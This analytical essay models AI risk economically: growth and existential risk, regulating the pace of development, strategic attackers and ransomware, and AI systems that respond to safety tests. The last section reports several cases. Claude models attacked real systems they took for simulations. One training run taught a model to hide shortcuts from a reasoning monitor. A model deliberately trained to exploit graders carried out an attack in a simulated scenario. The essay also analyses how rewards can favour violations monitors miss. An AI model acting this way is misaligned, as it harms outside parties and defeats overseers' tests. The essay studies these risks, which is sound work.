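Faster technological progress does not always increase total risk, even if it makes each year more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that models like Jones's wrongly assume that a society which stops growing is perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, a society that stops growing still faces its danger indefinitely. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

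Part of the reason is that faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. Suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 0.5% a year that will disappear once technology is four times as advanced. At 2% growth a year, reaching that point takes 69 years, and the total risk is 29%. At 4%, it takes 35 years, and the total risk is 16%.

Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety, because a year of life is worth more to them as they get richer. By Jones's numbers, with γ at 2, removing a 0.1% chance of extinction is worth about 0.6% of consumption today. It would be worth 1.3% if consumption doubled and 2.7% if it quadrupled. The yearly risk can therefore rise while a society is still fairly poor and then fall as it spends more on safety, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. In the 2024 version of their paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this rise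 and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve.

This argument is strong evidence against the idea that stagnation is safe, but it relies on several conditions that AI might not meet. One is that the hazard depends mainly on how advanced technology is, not on how fast it is changing. If doubling the growth rate also doubled the yearly hazard in the example, the total risk would stay at 29%. If the hazard rose with the growth rate to the power of 1.5, the total would be 39%. Whether acceleration is dangerous therefore depends on the same unknown exponent as in Jones's model.

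The 2024 working paper's claim also depends on acceleration being "sector-neutral", meaning that it speeds up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. METR's evidence from Anthropic mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. If AI speeds up that kind of work most, it could advance capabilities faster than safety, where the right answer is often unclear.

In the first version of the paper, from 2020, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable even with balanced growth if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

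Greater spending on safety depends on people getting richer and on someone being able to act on their willingness to pay for it. AI capability has improved enormously so far without much effect on GDP, so the public has had most of the acceleration without the wealth that is supposed to pay for safety. Rivalry could also block the spending, however rich people get. In a forum discussion of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology at any level of consumption. The race model supports this objection, since getting richer doesn't make its teams more careful unless they also come to care less about losing.

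### Regulating the pace of development

If capability depended on time alone, a regulator would only have to decide how widely people could use each new system. When deployment feeds back into capability, the regulator also has to consider how fast developers build the next system, and limits on customers are a poor way to control that. A cap on what hospitals and banks may do with AI reduces developers' revenue, but developers can still use their strongest systems in their own research. A limit on that internal use, or on the computing power for AI-led research, would act on the feedback directly.

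The case for slowing down depends on how the danger changes with speed. In Jones's first model, if society still wants the full 55-fold rise in consumption, halving the pace would double the time needed to 80 years. If the hazard is proportional to the pace raised to the power 1.5, the total risk would fall from 33% to 25%. If the power is 1, the total risk would not change, and if it is below 1, slowing down would raise the total risk. The model also leaves out the harm from the extra 40 years, when people would be poorer and many would die before the benefits arrived. A regulator would need some evidence that danger rises faster than progress before accepting that harm.

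A slowdown by one developer could easily backfire. In the race example, a leader that paused until its lead fell from 0.2 to 0.1 would make its system 20% safe instead of 40%. A slowdown that applied equally to both teams would preserve the lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and wants a pause to be verifiable. That fits the model, because a developer that couldn't check on its rivals would have good reason to keep going.

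Checking on developers requires measurements, and Anthropic proposes tracking how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how developers divide their computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. But in the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, so publishing detailed figures could intensify the race. METR's assessment ran into a related problem, as Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A regulator could reduce this danger by collecting the details confidentially and publishing only whether each developer is within the agreed limits.

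The regulator would also have to act early. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If each generation of AI helps to build the next one sooner, a six-month review could finish after the system it examined has been replaced.

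## Attackers who choose their targets and effort

Criminals and spies can use better AI too, and they decide whom to use it on. A strategic attacker chooses targets and effort according to what there is to gain. The attackers in Choi's model are passive, so a hospital with ten times as much worth stealing as its neighbour faces no more attacks.

### Guarding against chance and against an opponent

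In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how a defender with a limited budget should protect several sites from each kind of threat. Suppose a hospital has $4 million to protect its billing and imaging systems, and exactly one of them will fail. Losing billing would cost $10 million, and losing imaging $9 million. Each million spent protecting a system cuts the loss from its failure by $1 million for billing and $2 million for imaging.

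| How the hospital spends $4 million | Average loss if each system is equally likely to fail | Loss if an attacker picks the system |
|---|---|---|
| All on imaging | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 on billing, 1 on imaging | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| In proportion to the possible losses | 6.6 | 7.9 |

If the hospital faces only chance failures, it should spend its money where each dollar does the most good. That plan fails against an attacker, who will target billing instead, so the hospital does better to spread the money until both systems are equally unattractive. Golany and colleagues found that spending in proportion to potential losses, as many organisations do, is not the best policy in either case.

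American agencies that protect infrastructure from terrorists have often relied on a formula that multiplies threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Choi's expected loss is a similar product. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors. Suppose a system is open to attack half the time, an attack comes half the time, and a successful attack causes a loss of 10. The formula gives an expected loss of 2.5. But if the attacker watches the system and strikes only when it is open, the expected loss is 5. A second system with a threat of 60%, a vulnerability of 60%, the same potential loss and no attacker watching it would score 3.6, so an agency using the formula would protect the second system first, even though the first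 has the higher expected loss.

Even a good estimate of which attacks are likely can become wrong if the attacker sees it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the list might skip the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacks the experts ranked as most likely then don't happen. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might choose whichever attack is at the top of the list, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

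Keeping the estimates secret doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of their examples, a terrorist can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from each to 200,000. The attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Defending against B alone, which seems the obvious choice because B looks better to the attacker, saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000.

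An attacker who can research both plans sometimes learns that neither will work and gives up, so he attacks only 72% of the time. Brown and Cox add that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, but that is true only of the number of attacks. Every one of those attacks succeeds, whereas an attacker who can't do any research always tries B and succeeds only 60% of the time. AI could therefore increase firms' risk by making it easier to probe their software before attacking.

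Critics pointed out that these examples are tiny. Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. But it isn't enough to show how much a firm's decisions would change, which requires a model that includes the attacker.

### A breach model with an attacker in it

The following version of Choi's model is an illustration and not his own. The firm first chooses deployment (α). Then the firm chooses its defence spending (d) at the same time as an attacker chooses how much effort to make (a), measured in the same units. The probability of a breach is

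a/(a + d)

which is Choi's formula with the attacker's effort in place of deployment. A breach still does damage of λαθ, where λ is loss severity and θ is capability. To the attacker, it is worth κ times that damage. The attacker's prize ratio (κ) is 1 if the thief gains exactly what the victim loses, and less than 1 if the breach destroys more than it transfers.

The firm minimises its security burden, and the attacker maximises the expected prize minus the cost of the effort:

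firm's burden = [a/(a + d)] × λαθ + d

attacker's profit = [a/(a + d)] × κλαθ − a

Each side keeps spending until its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. For the firm, that happens when a × λαθ/(a + d)² = 1, and for the attacker, when d × κλαθ/(a + d)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if a = κd. The breach probability is therefore

κ/(1 + κ)

and the firm spends λαθ × κ/(1 + κ)² on defence. Adding the expected damage gives

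security burden = λαθ × κ(2 + κ)/(1 + κ)²

If κ is 1, the attacker succeeds half the time and the burden is three-quarters of the damage from a breach. Subtracting this from the productivity terms in Choi's profit formula gives the best deployment:

α = θ + μ − 0.75λθ

or zero if that is negative. The next table compares the two models for a healthcare firm, with readiness (μ) and loss severity (λ) both at 2.

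| Best deployment | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 4 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive attacker | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Strategic attacker, κ = 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The firm deploys more against a strategic attacker when the AI is weak, because there is little to steal and the attacker doesn't try hard. In Choi's model, the pressure from attackers is 1 per unit of deployment, whatever is at stake. With a strategic attacker it is λθ/4. If λ is 2, that comes to 0.5 when θ is 1, 1 when θ is 2, and 2 when θ is 4.

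In the passive model, deployment recovers because the burden grows only with the square root of capability. A strategic attacker responds to the bigger prize, so the burden grows in proportion to capability, and each additional unit of capability θ changes the best deployment by 1 − 0.75λ. If λ exceeds 4/3, this change is negative at every level of capability, so deployment does not recover as the AI improves.

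With a strategic attacker, a healthcare executive who limits deployment and waits for AI good enough to justify more makes things worse, though that plan could work in the passive model. Containment helps in both models, but it helps more in the strategic one. When θ is 4, halving λ raises deployment from 1.34 to 3.00 with a passive attacker and from zero to 3.00 with a strategic one.

A strategic attacker doesn't always reduce deployment. Choi's finance firm has a λ of 1.25, below the 4/3 cutoff. It turned down the newer system in his model, but here its profit would rise from 2.06 with the older system to 2.26 with the newer one. The 2026 breach costs put healthcare's λ at about 1.32, also close to the cutoff, so its deployment would stay almost flat as AI improves. The cutoff depends on the arbitrary scale on which Choi measures λ, so the table shows how the shape of the curve changes,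 not which industries are in trouble.

The two models differ in how deployment affects risk as well as in the attacker's motives. In Choi's model, each new AI agent gives intruders another way in, while in this model deployment matters only because it enlarges the prize. Choi also considers a harsher version in which the number of ways in grows faster than deployment. He reads it as a rough picture of attackers who can concentrate on one weak point while the firm has to guard them all. More deployment then raises the breach probability even when the firm defends itself as well as it can, but the model still has no attacker who decides whether an attack is worthwhile.

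Real attackers also can't increase their effort forever. If a shortage of skilled hackers capped that effort, the burden would again grow with the square root of capability, and deployment would eventually recover. AI that can do a hacker's work would raise the cap.

### Predicting the attacker's response

According to *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008), managers tend to treat security like any other investment. They estimate the threat and then choose the best level of spending against it, an approach called decision theory. Game theory also accounts for how hackers will react to that spending. The firm usually earns more with game theory, unless its estimate of the hackers' effort is already close to the truth.

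Suppose that in this contest the healthcare firm has a deployment of 1 and a capability of 2. It spends 1 on defence, attackers spend 1, and the firm's profit is 0.50. The firm is considering a system with a capability of 4, which would double the damage from a breach from 4 to 8 if deployment stayed at 1. Assuming that attackers will still spend 1, the firm plans to raise its defence spending to 1.83. It expects the chance of a breach to fall from 50% to 35% and its profit to rise to 0.84.

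The attackers notice that the prize has doubled and roughly double their effort. The chance of a breach is 52%, and the firm loses 0.50. Its security budget was almost right, since a firm that foresaw the attackers' response would have spent 2.00, but buying the system was an expensive mistake.

A year later, the firm has seen the extra attacks and its estimate is nearly exact. Cavusoglu and colleagues likewise find that the advantage of game theory shrinks as a firm learns from experience. But by then this firm has suffered a year of losses, and if it upgrades every year, each upgrade will make its estimate out of date again.

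### Deterring attacks

A firm may do better by building its defences before the attacker decides. Cavusoglu and colleagues find that the firm earns the most when it moves first. In the contest, an attacker who sees the defence will make an effort only if the firm's spending on it, d, is less than κλαθ, so a firm that spends that much makes attacking it pointless.

Complete deterrence minimizes the firm's burden if κ is at most 1/2. If κ is higher, the last bit of deterrence costs more than it saves, so the firm spends λαθ/(4κ) and accepts some risk. The table gives the burden as a share of the damage a breach would do.

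| Prize ratio (κ) | Breach probability, both choose at once | Burden, both choose at once | Breach probability, firm goes first | Burden, firm goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.36 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.56 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.89 | 75% | 0.88 |

Unlike bad weather, an attacker who chooses targets can be deterred by strong defenses. With κ = 0.25 and λ = 2, a healthcare firm that moves first would raise its deployment from 2.5 to 4.5 as AI improves from θ = 1 to θ = 5, and nobody would attack it. Better AI would reduce deployment only if λ were above 4.

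The firm gains nothing by moving first when κ is 1. When κ is 2, it gains slightly by committing to spend less than it otherwise would, because more defence would make a determined attacker try harder. *Information Security Investment When Hackers Disseminate Knowledge* studies a contest over time in which hackers share what they learn. There, too, hackers invest the most when both sides move at the same time, and the firm invests the most when it moves first.

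Deterrence requires the attacker to see the defence and believe in it. A hacker can't see a firm's security budget the way a burglar can see a steel door, and a firm that published the details of its defences would also help people get around them. It could more safely publicise an independent audit, or that it has backups that work. Deterrence also assumes that attackers want a profit. A government that wants to shut down a hospital during a war may value the breach at far more than the hospital loses from it.

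### Shrinking the prize

In Choi's model, a regulator can influence deployment, defence and damage. If the attacker is strategic, the regulator can also use κ, because making a breach less profitable for the attacker protects the firm even if the breach would do just as much damage.

For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, κ is probably below 1. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023, and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. Victims also lose business, pay lawyers and rebuild their systems, and the attackers get none of that money. If these costs are at least as large as the ransom, κ is at most 1/2, which is low enough to make complete deterrence worthwhile. Some victims also refuse to pay, which lowers κ further.

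Stolen money, by contrast, is worth about as much to the thief as to the owner. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that hold digital wallets or payment credentials and spend without a human approving each transaction. A hospital that gives its agent a payment account therefore raises κ and the damage from a breach. A low spending limit on the account would reduce both.

Attackers seem to base their ransom demands on what victims can pay. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) cites research by Cong and colleagues, which found that ransomware gangs look for a victim's financial statements among the first things, and that the more sophisticated gangs also search for insurance policies. TechTarget quotes a ransom note that invited victims to reveal their insurance limit and promised not to demand more than $10 million from a firm insured for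 that amount.

In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, using records from the Dutch police and a firm that helps victims, and 237 negotiation transcripts. They describe gangs that divide their victims into markets. Small victims get a low fixed price, because haggling with them isn't worth the time, and wealthy ones get a high opening demand with room for a discount. Victims with higher revenue were more likely to negotiate and to be offered a discount. Victims who faced high demands were also more likely to pay, because those who got as far as a discount had the most reason to settle.

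The history of ransomware also fits a model in which attackers respond to profit. In figures collected by Meurs and colleagues, the average payment reported by one professional negotiator rose from $6,000 in 2018 to $1.13 million in 2025. Ransomware rose from about 1% of publicly reported incidents at businesses in 2016 to 40% in 2024. The methods of breaking in hardly changed. A passive model cannot explain this, though causation may run both ways, since gangs that put more work into each attack can demand more.

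Working backups sharply reduced the chance that a victim paid. Suppose a firm loses 10 in a breach and the attacker gains 10, and backups cut the firm's loss to 8 and the attacker's gain to 3. If both sides choose their effort at the same time, the firm's burden falls from 7.5 to 3.8. A measure that cut both the loss and the gain to 8 would leave a burden of 6.0. A firm that judged backups only by how much damage they prevent would therefore miss more than half of their value.

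Insurance can raise or lower what an attacker gains. In Perdikakis's model, the largest ransom an attacker can demand is the harm to the firm from refusing, plus what the insurer contributes to a ransom, minus what the insurer pays if the firm refuses. Suppose refusing would cost the firm 10 and the attacker could sell the stolen data for 2. An uninsured firm would pay up to 10. If its policy contributed 6 towards ransoms, it would pay up to 16. If its policy covered the whole cost of refusing and no ransom, it would pay nothing, and the attacker would get only the 2 from selling the data.

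That second policy works because the attacker can see it. If attackers can't see the policy and firms are short of cash, Perdikakis finds that insurance can raise ransom payments and leave firms worse off, and that a legal cap on ransom cover can help. His model holds the chance of a successful attack fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a fully insured firm would stop defending itself. Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that insured victims were more likely to pay, which weakens the case for banning ransom cover outright.

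Some governments want to go further and ban the payments themselves, as Britain has proposed for operators of critical infrastructure. A ban makes each breach worse for a victim that would have paid to get its files back, so it helps only if it discourages enough attacks. Suppose a breach costs a firm 10 without a ban, including a ransom of 6. With a ban it costs 15, but the attacker gets only 1.5 from selling the data. The firm's burden falls from 6.1 to 2.6 if both sides choose at the same time. The result depends on attackers believing that victims will comply, because a gang that expects secret payments will keep attacking.

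Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that average ransom payments at the insurer Cowbell fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025, partly because its customers had better plans and backups. Yet ransomware attacks rose by 45% in 2025. If smaller payments were the only change, attacks should have fallen. Attacking may also have become cheaper, or the gangs may have moved on to easier victims.

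### Attacks that move, and breaches that spread

A ban that covers only power stations and hospitals might send the gangs to schools. A firm that makes itself a harder target can likewise send attackers to other firms. Suppose an attacker will rob one of two identical clinics, costing the victim 10. An alarm costs 2 and affects only which clinic the attacker chooses. The attacker robs the clinic without an alarm, or picks at random if both or neither have one.

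With no alarms, each clinic expects to lose 5. If only one clinic buys an alarm, it pays 2 and is safe, while the other loses 10 for certain. So both buy alarms, the attacker picks at random again, and each clinic's expected cost rises to 7. A regulator who ordered clinics to spend more on alarms would add to the waste. Getting both clinics to contain their breaches, so that a robbery cost 5 instead of 10, would halve the expected loss whichever clinic the attacker chose.

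Competition for customers could also drive such spending. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models digital platforms that compete for users while hackers choose which platform to target. Better security increases a platform's market share, and when one platform strengthens its defences, its rivals have more reason to strengthen theirs. Unlike the clinics' alarms, this spending may protect users as well as redirect attackers.

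Firms that share systems have the opposite problem. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study risks that depend partly on what others do, such as an unscreened bag passed from one airline to another. They find that when everyone is alike, there are often two stable outcomes, with either everybody or nobody paying for protection.

Suppose two hospitals exchange records. Each has a 20% chance of a direct breach that costs 10, and can prevent it by spending 1.8. An unprotected hospital also has a 25% chance of passing a breach on to its partner, whose own protection can't stop it.

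| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays for protection | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Hospital doesn't pay | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Each hospital is better off paying for protection if its partner does, and not paying if its partner doesn't. They can therefore get stuck at a cost of 4.0 each when each could face only 1.8. With only two hospitals, either one can fix this by paying first, because the other will follow. In a network of eleven, a hospital whose ten partners were all unprotected would spend no more than 0.11 on the same protection, because a breach would probably reach it anyway. One hospital paying first can't fix that, but a rule requiring all eleven to pay would leave every one of them better off.

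Compulsory spending is therefore wasteful for the clinics but valuable for the hospitals. AI agents may make the hospitals' problem more common, because an intruder can use an agent with access to several organisations' systems to move between them. Before ordering firms to spend more, a regulator should ask whether the spending would stop attacks or only divert them to other targets.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

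So far, a unit of attack and a unit of defence have cost the same. If they don't, the formulas still work with an adjusted prize ratio:

effective κ = κ × (cost of a unit of defence / cost of a unit of attack)

If AI makes both sides ten times as efficient, the ratio doesn't change, so the breach probability and the burden stay the same. But if AI cuts the cost of attacks to a quarter and the cost of defence only to half, an effective κ of 0.5 becomes 1. A firm that could have deterred every attack by going first now suffers a breach half the time, and its burden rises from half of the damage to three-quarters.

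Nobody has measured this ratio, and the evidence is mixed. Choi cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got its Claude Code agent to carry out major stages of the operation automatically. But in IBM's 2026 study, organisations that used AI heavily in security had cheaper breaches, though they may have differed in other ways.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't establish a clear practical gain in finding them. That mix could favour attackers, because defenders mostly need to find flaws and fix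 them. The restricted release helps defenders by letting some of them secure their software first, as long as attackers have no similar model.

Even if attackers and defenders improve equally, the balance between them may shift in practice. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) argues that this can happen when both sides do more of everything, and that AI will have this effect by increasing the number of software flaws people can discover.

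Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, is more optimistic about scale. Automated attacks today mostly repeat one technique, so a target that stops the first attempt usually stops them all. AI could make every attempt different. Suppose a firm has n layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p, and faces N independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is

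1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. Keeping the risk that low against five million attempts would take only 27 layers. Faster attacks also matter little if the people hunting the attackers speed up equally, because each attempt is as likely to succeed as before and a few more layers make up for the extra attempts.

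The layers have to fail independently, and many don't. If there is a 1% chance that an intruder steals an administrator's password that opens every layer, adding layers can't bring the risk below 1%. This is a serious limitation, since most ransomware incidents start with stolen credentials, according to industry reports cited by Meurs and colleagues. The economist Susan Athey was more pessimistic than Lohn in a keynote abstract for WEIS (2026), a workshop on the economics of information security. She described catastrophic failures as likely and AI as adding to attackers' power.

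Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have broken stays broken until they are caught. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through undetected is about 4%, and doubling the number of layers would make it negligible.

A small drop in detection raises the risk just as quickly. If the chance of detection fell from 5% to 4%, the risk of a breach would jump from 4% to 59%, and at 2.5% detection a breach would be practically certain. So the balance between attacker and defender matters far more than the number of attacks, and a firm needs to know its detection rate quite precisely. Defences tested on a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so a firm that measured a 5% detection rate on last year's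 attacks may have a lower rate this year.

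## AI systems that respond to being tested

An AI system that recognises a safety test can make the results misleading, just as hackers who adapt can make a firm's test of its defences misleading. The catastrophe models leave this out because they treat misalignment as a random event with a fixed probability. In practice, a system's behaviour can depend on whether it treats a situation as a test, what its training rewarded and how much access it has.

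### What a passed test is worth

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and every aligned system passes a safety test. If q is the share of misaligned systems that also pass, then

risk after a pass = 0.1q/(0.9 + 0.1q)

The last column of the table assumes that misalignment always causes catastrophe. It uses Jones's risk cutoff of 4.9%, which holds when γ is 2 and AI doesn't extend life.

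| Misaligned systems that pass | Chance that the system passes | Risk after a pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.55% | Deploy |
| 25% | 92.5% | 2.7% | Deploy |
| 50% | 95% | 5.3% | Refuse |
| 90% | 99% | 9.1% | Refuse |

The decision changes when q reaches about 46%. This result rests on the extreme assumption that every misaligned system would cause a catastrophe. If only one misaligned system in ten would kill everyone, the risk would be 1% without any test, and society should deploy in every row.

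Repeating the test helps only if misaligned systems pass by luck. If every misaligned system has a 50% chance of passing each test, five passes in a row reduce the risk to 0.35%. But if half of them recognise every test and pass, while the other half always fail, the first pass reduces the risk to 5.3% and further passes don't lower it. A planner who saw only the first result couldn't tell which case applied.

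### Models that called the real internet a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides the best-documented recent evidence on how models respond to apparent tests. It covers Anthropic's investigation of four incidents involving its Claude models. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a secret. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In seven runs, four models attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

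In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation, and it clearly recognised signs of a real system only about 1% of the time. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, adding stronger hints that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger hints.

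Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, even though it acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. In replays, it engaged with the company's systems 69% of the time, and more evidence that they were real hardly changed that rate. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. A single probability of misalignment can't describe a model whose behaviour changes this much when one line of text is added.

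Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents don't show that AI systems behave well in tests in order to misbehave later. If anything, they show AI systems behaving worse when they treat a setting as fake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning included some description of the setting as fake. Suppose a model does harm in 80% of the tasks it treats as fake and in none of the others, and it mistakes a real task for a fake one 1% of the time. An obviously artificial test would then overstate the rate of harm on real tasks a hundredfold.

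The incidents also don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Anthropic's automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The company relied heavily on AI graders to assess its own models, but has commissioned METR to investigate independently. The configuration mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

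One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a way to estimate q, the share of misaligned systems that pass. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how tasks are graded. In a simulated attack scenario, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the production models never did. A single-run test would miss it 62% of the time. If all misaligned systems behaved like this one, a pass would leave a risk of 6.4%, and five clean, independent runs would leave about 1%. But Anthropic hadn't trained this version to recognise tests, and a system that could recognise them might be much harder to catch.

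### Training that hides shortcuts

Training can also change what a test can detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model used shortcut-related terms 61% less often, but signs of actual shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's full safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

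If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it discussed openly fell by only about 10%. Someone judging progress by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though its behaviour got worse.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since the penalty may just have discouraged certain words. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But ordinary training could have produced the extra shortcuts, so the comparison is not evidence that the penalty caused those too. Shortcuts on training tasks also don't show that a system would do serious harm.

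The episode suggests that a developer should be careful about training on a test's results. Suppose 5% of misaligned systems pass the test in the earlier example. A developer who discards every system that fails faces a risk of 0.55%. A developer who instead retrains the failures until they pass might fix half of them and teach the other half only to pass. Every system would then pass, but the risk would be 5.25%, above Jones's cutoff. Retraining would have to fix at least 54% of the failures to bring the risk below the cutoff.

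*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why training might favour violations that go undetected. Suppose a system earns 10 for finishing a task and loses 20 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It finishes 40% of tasks when it follows the rules and 90% when it breaks them, so following them earns 4 on average and breaking them earns 9 minus the average penalty. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the average penalty is 6 and breaking the rules earns only 3, so training favours following them. If further training makes violations harder to spot and the monitor catches only 15%, breaking the rules earns 6, and training favours that instead. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not solve this, because a system that can distinguish it from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.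 This analysis of incentives shows which behaviour the rewards favour, but not how often training produces it.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem between people, in which a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can foresee or describe them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the rewards used to train AI are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that this makes misalignment routine and largely unavoidable. In one of its examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

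People fill many of the gaps in their contracts with unwritten terms. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way, because breaking it would bring criticism or a bill. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Anthropic's exercises had a similar gap, because the instructions never stated which systems were off limits. Even an explicit reminder of the limits didn't reliably stop Mythos 5 from taking a harmful step. It stopped in 90% of replays when researchers added the reminder just before the step, and in 40% when they added it three turns earlier.

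Contract theory also explains why stronger rewards can backfire. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Anthropic faced a comparable trade-off when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version included early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around the obstacle. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and the company released it, but now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. The chance of misalignment therefore depended partly on a product decision, which a model with a fixed hazard can't represent.

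Even a reward that correctly describes the principal's priorities can cause problems. Developers of medical AI often penalise a missed case of pneumonia more heavily than a false alarm, because doctors consider it the worse error. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found in two applications that it would be better to train the system without such unequal penalties and adjust its predictions afterwards. The penalties gave the right incentive for choosing a diagnosis but could weaken the incentive to learn how to tell the cases apart.

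The usual remedies for misbehavior by human agents may not work on AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that monitoring may fail if AI agents work very quickly or do surprising things, and that it is unclear how fines or social disapproval would affect them. Another remedy is to look for signals that only a well-aligned agent would find easy to send. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could be such a signal, since a misaligned system has more to lose from being corrected. But they acknowledge that a strategic system could ask often about decisions on which it already agrees with people, so the number of questions it asks wouldn't be enough to show that it is aligned.

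### Deciding what to delegate

People routinely delegate to agents whose interests differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates three properties that determine whether delegating is worthwhile: the agent's alignment, its accuracy, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it. A single probability of misalignment covers alignment but leaves out accuracy and reach.

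In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it, because the average is 2. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a bad box or rejects a good one. Her average under Bob is 1.92, and she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict using a score that also penalises missed gains.)

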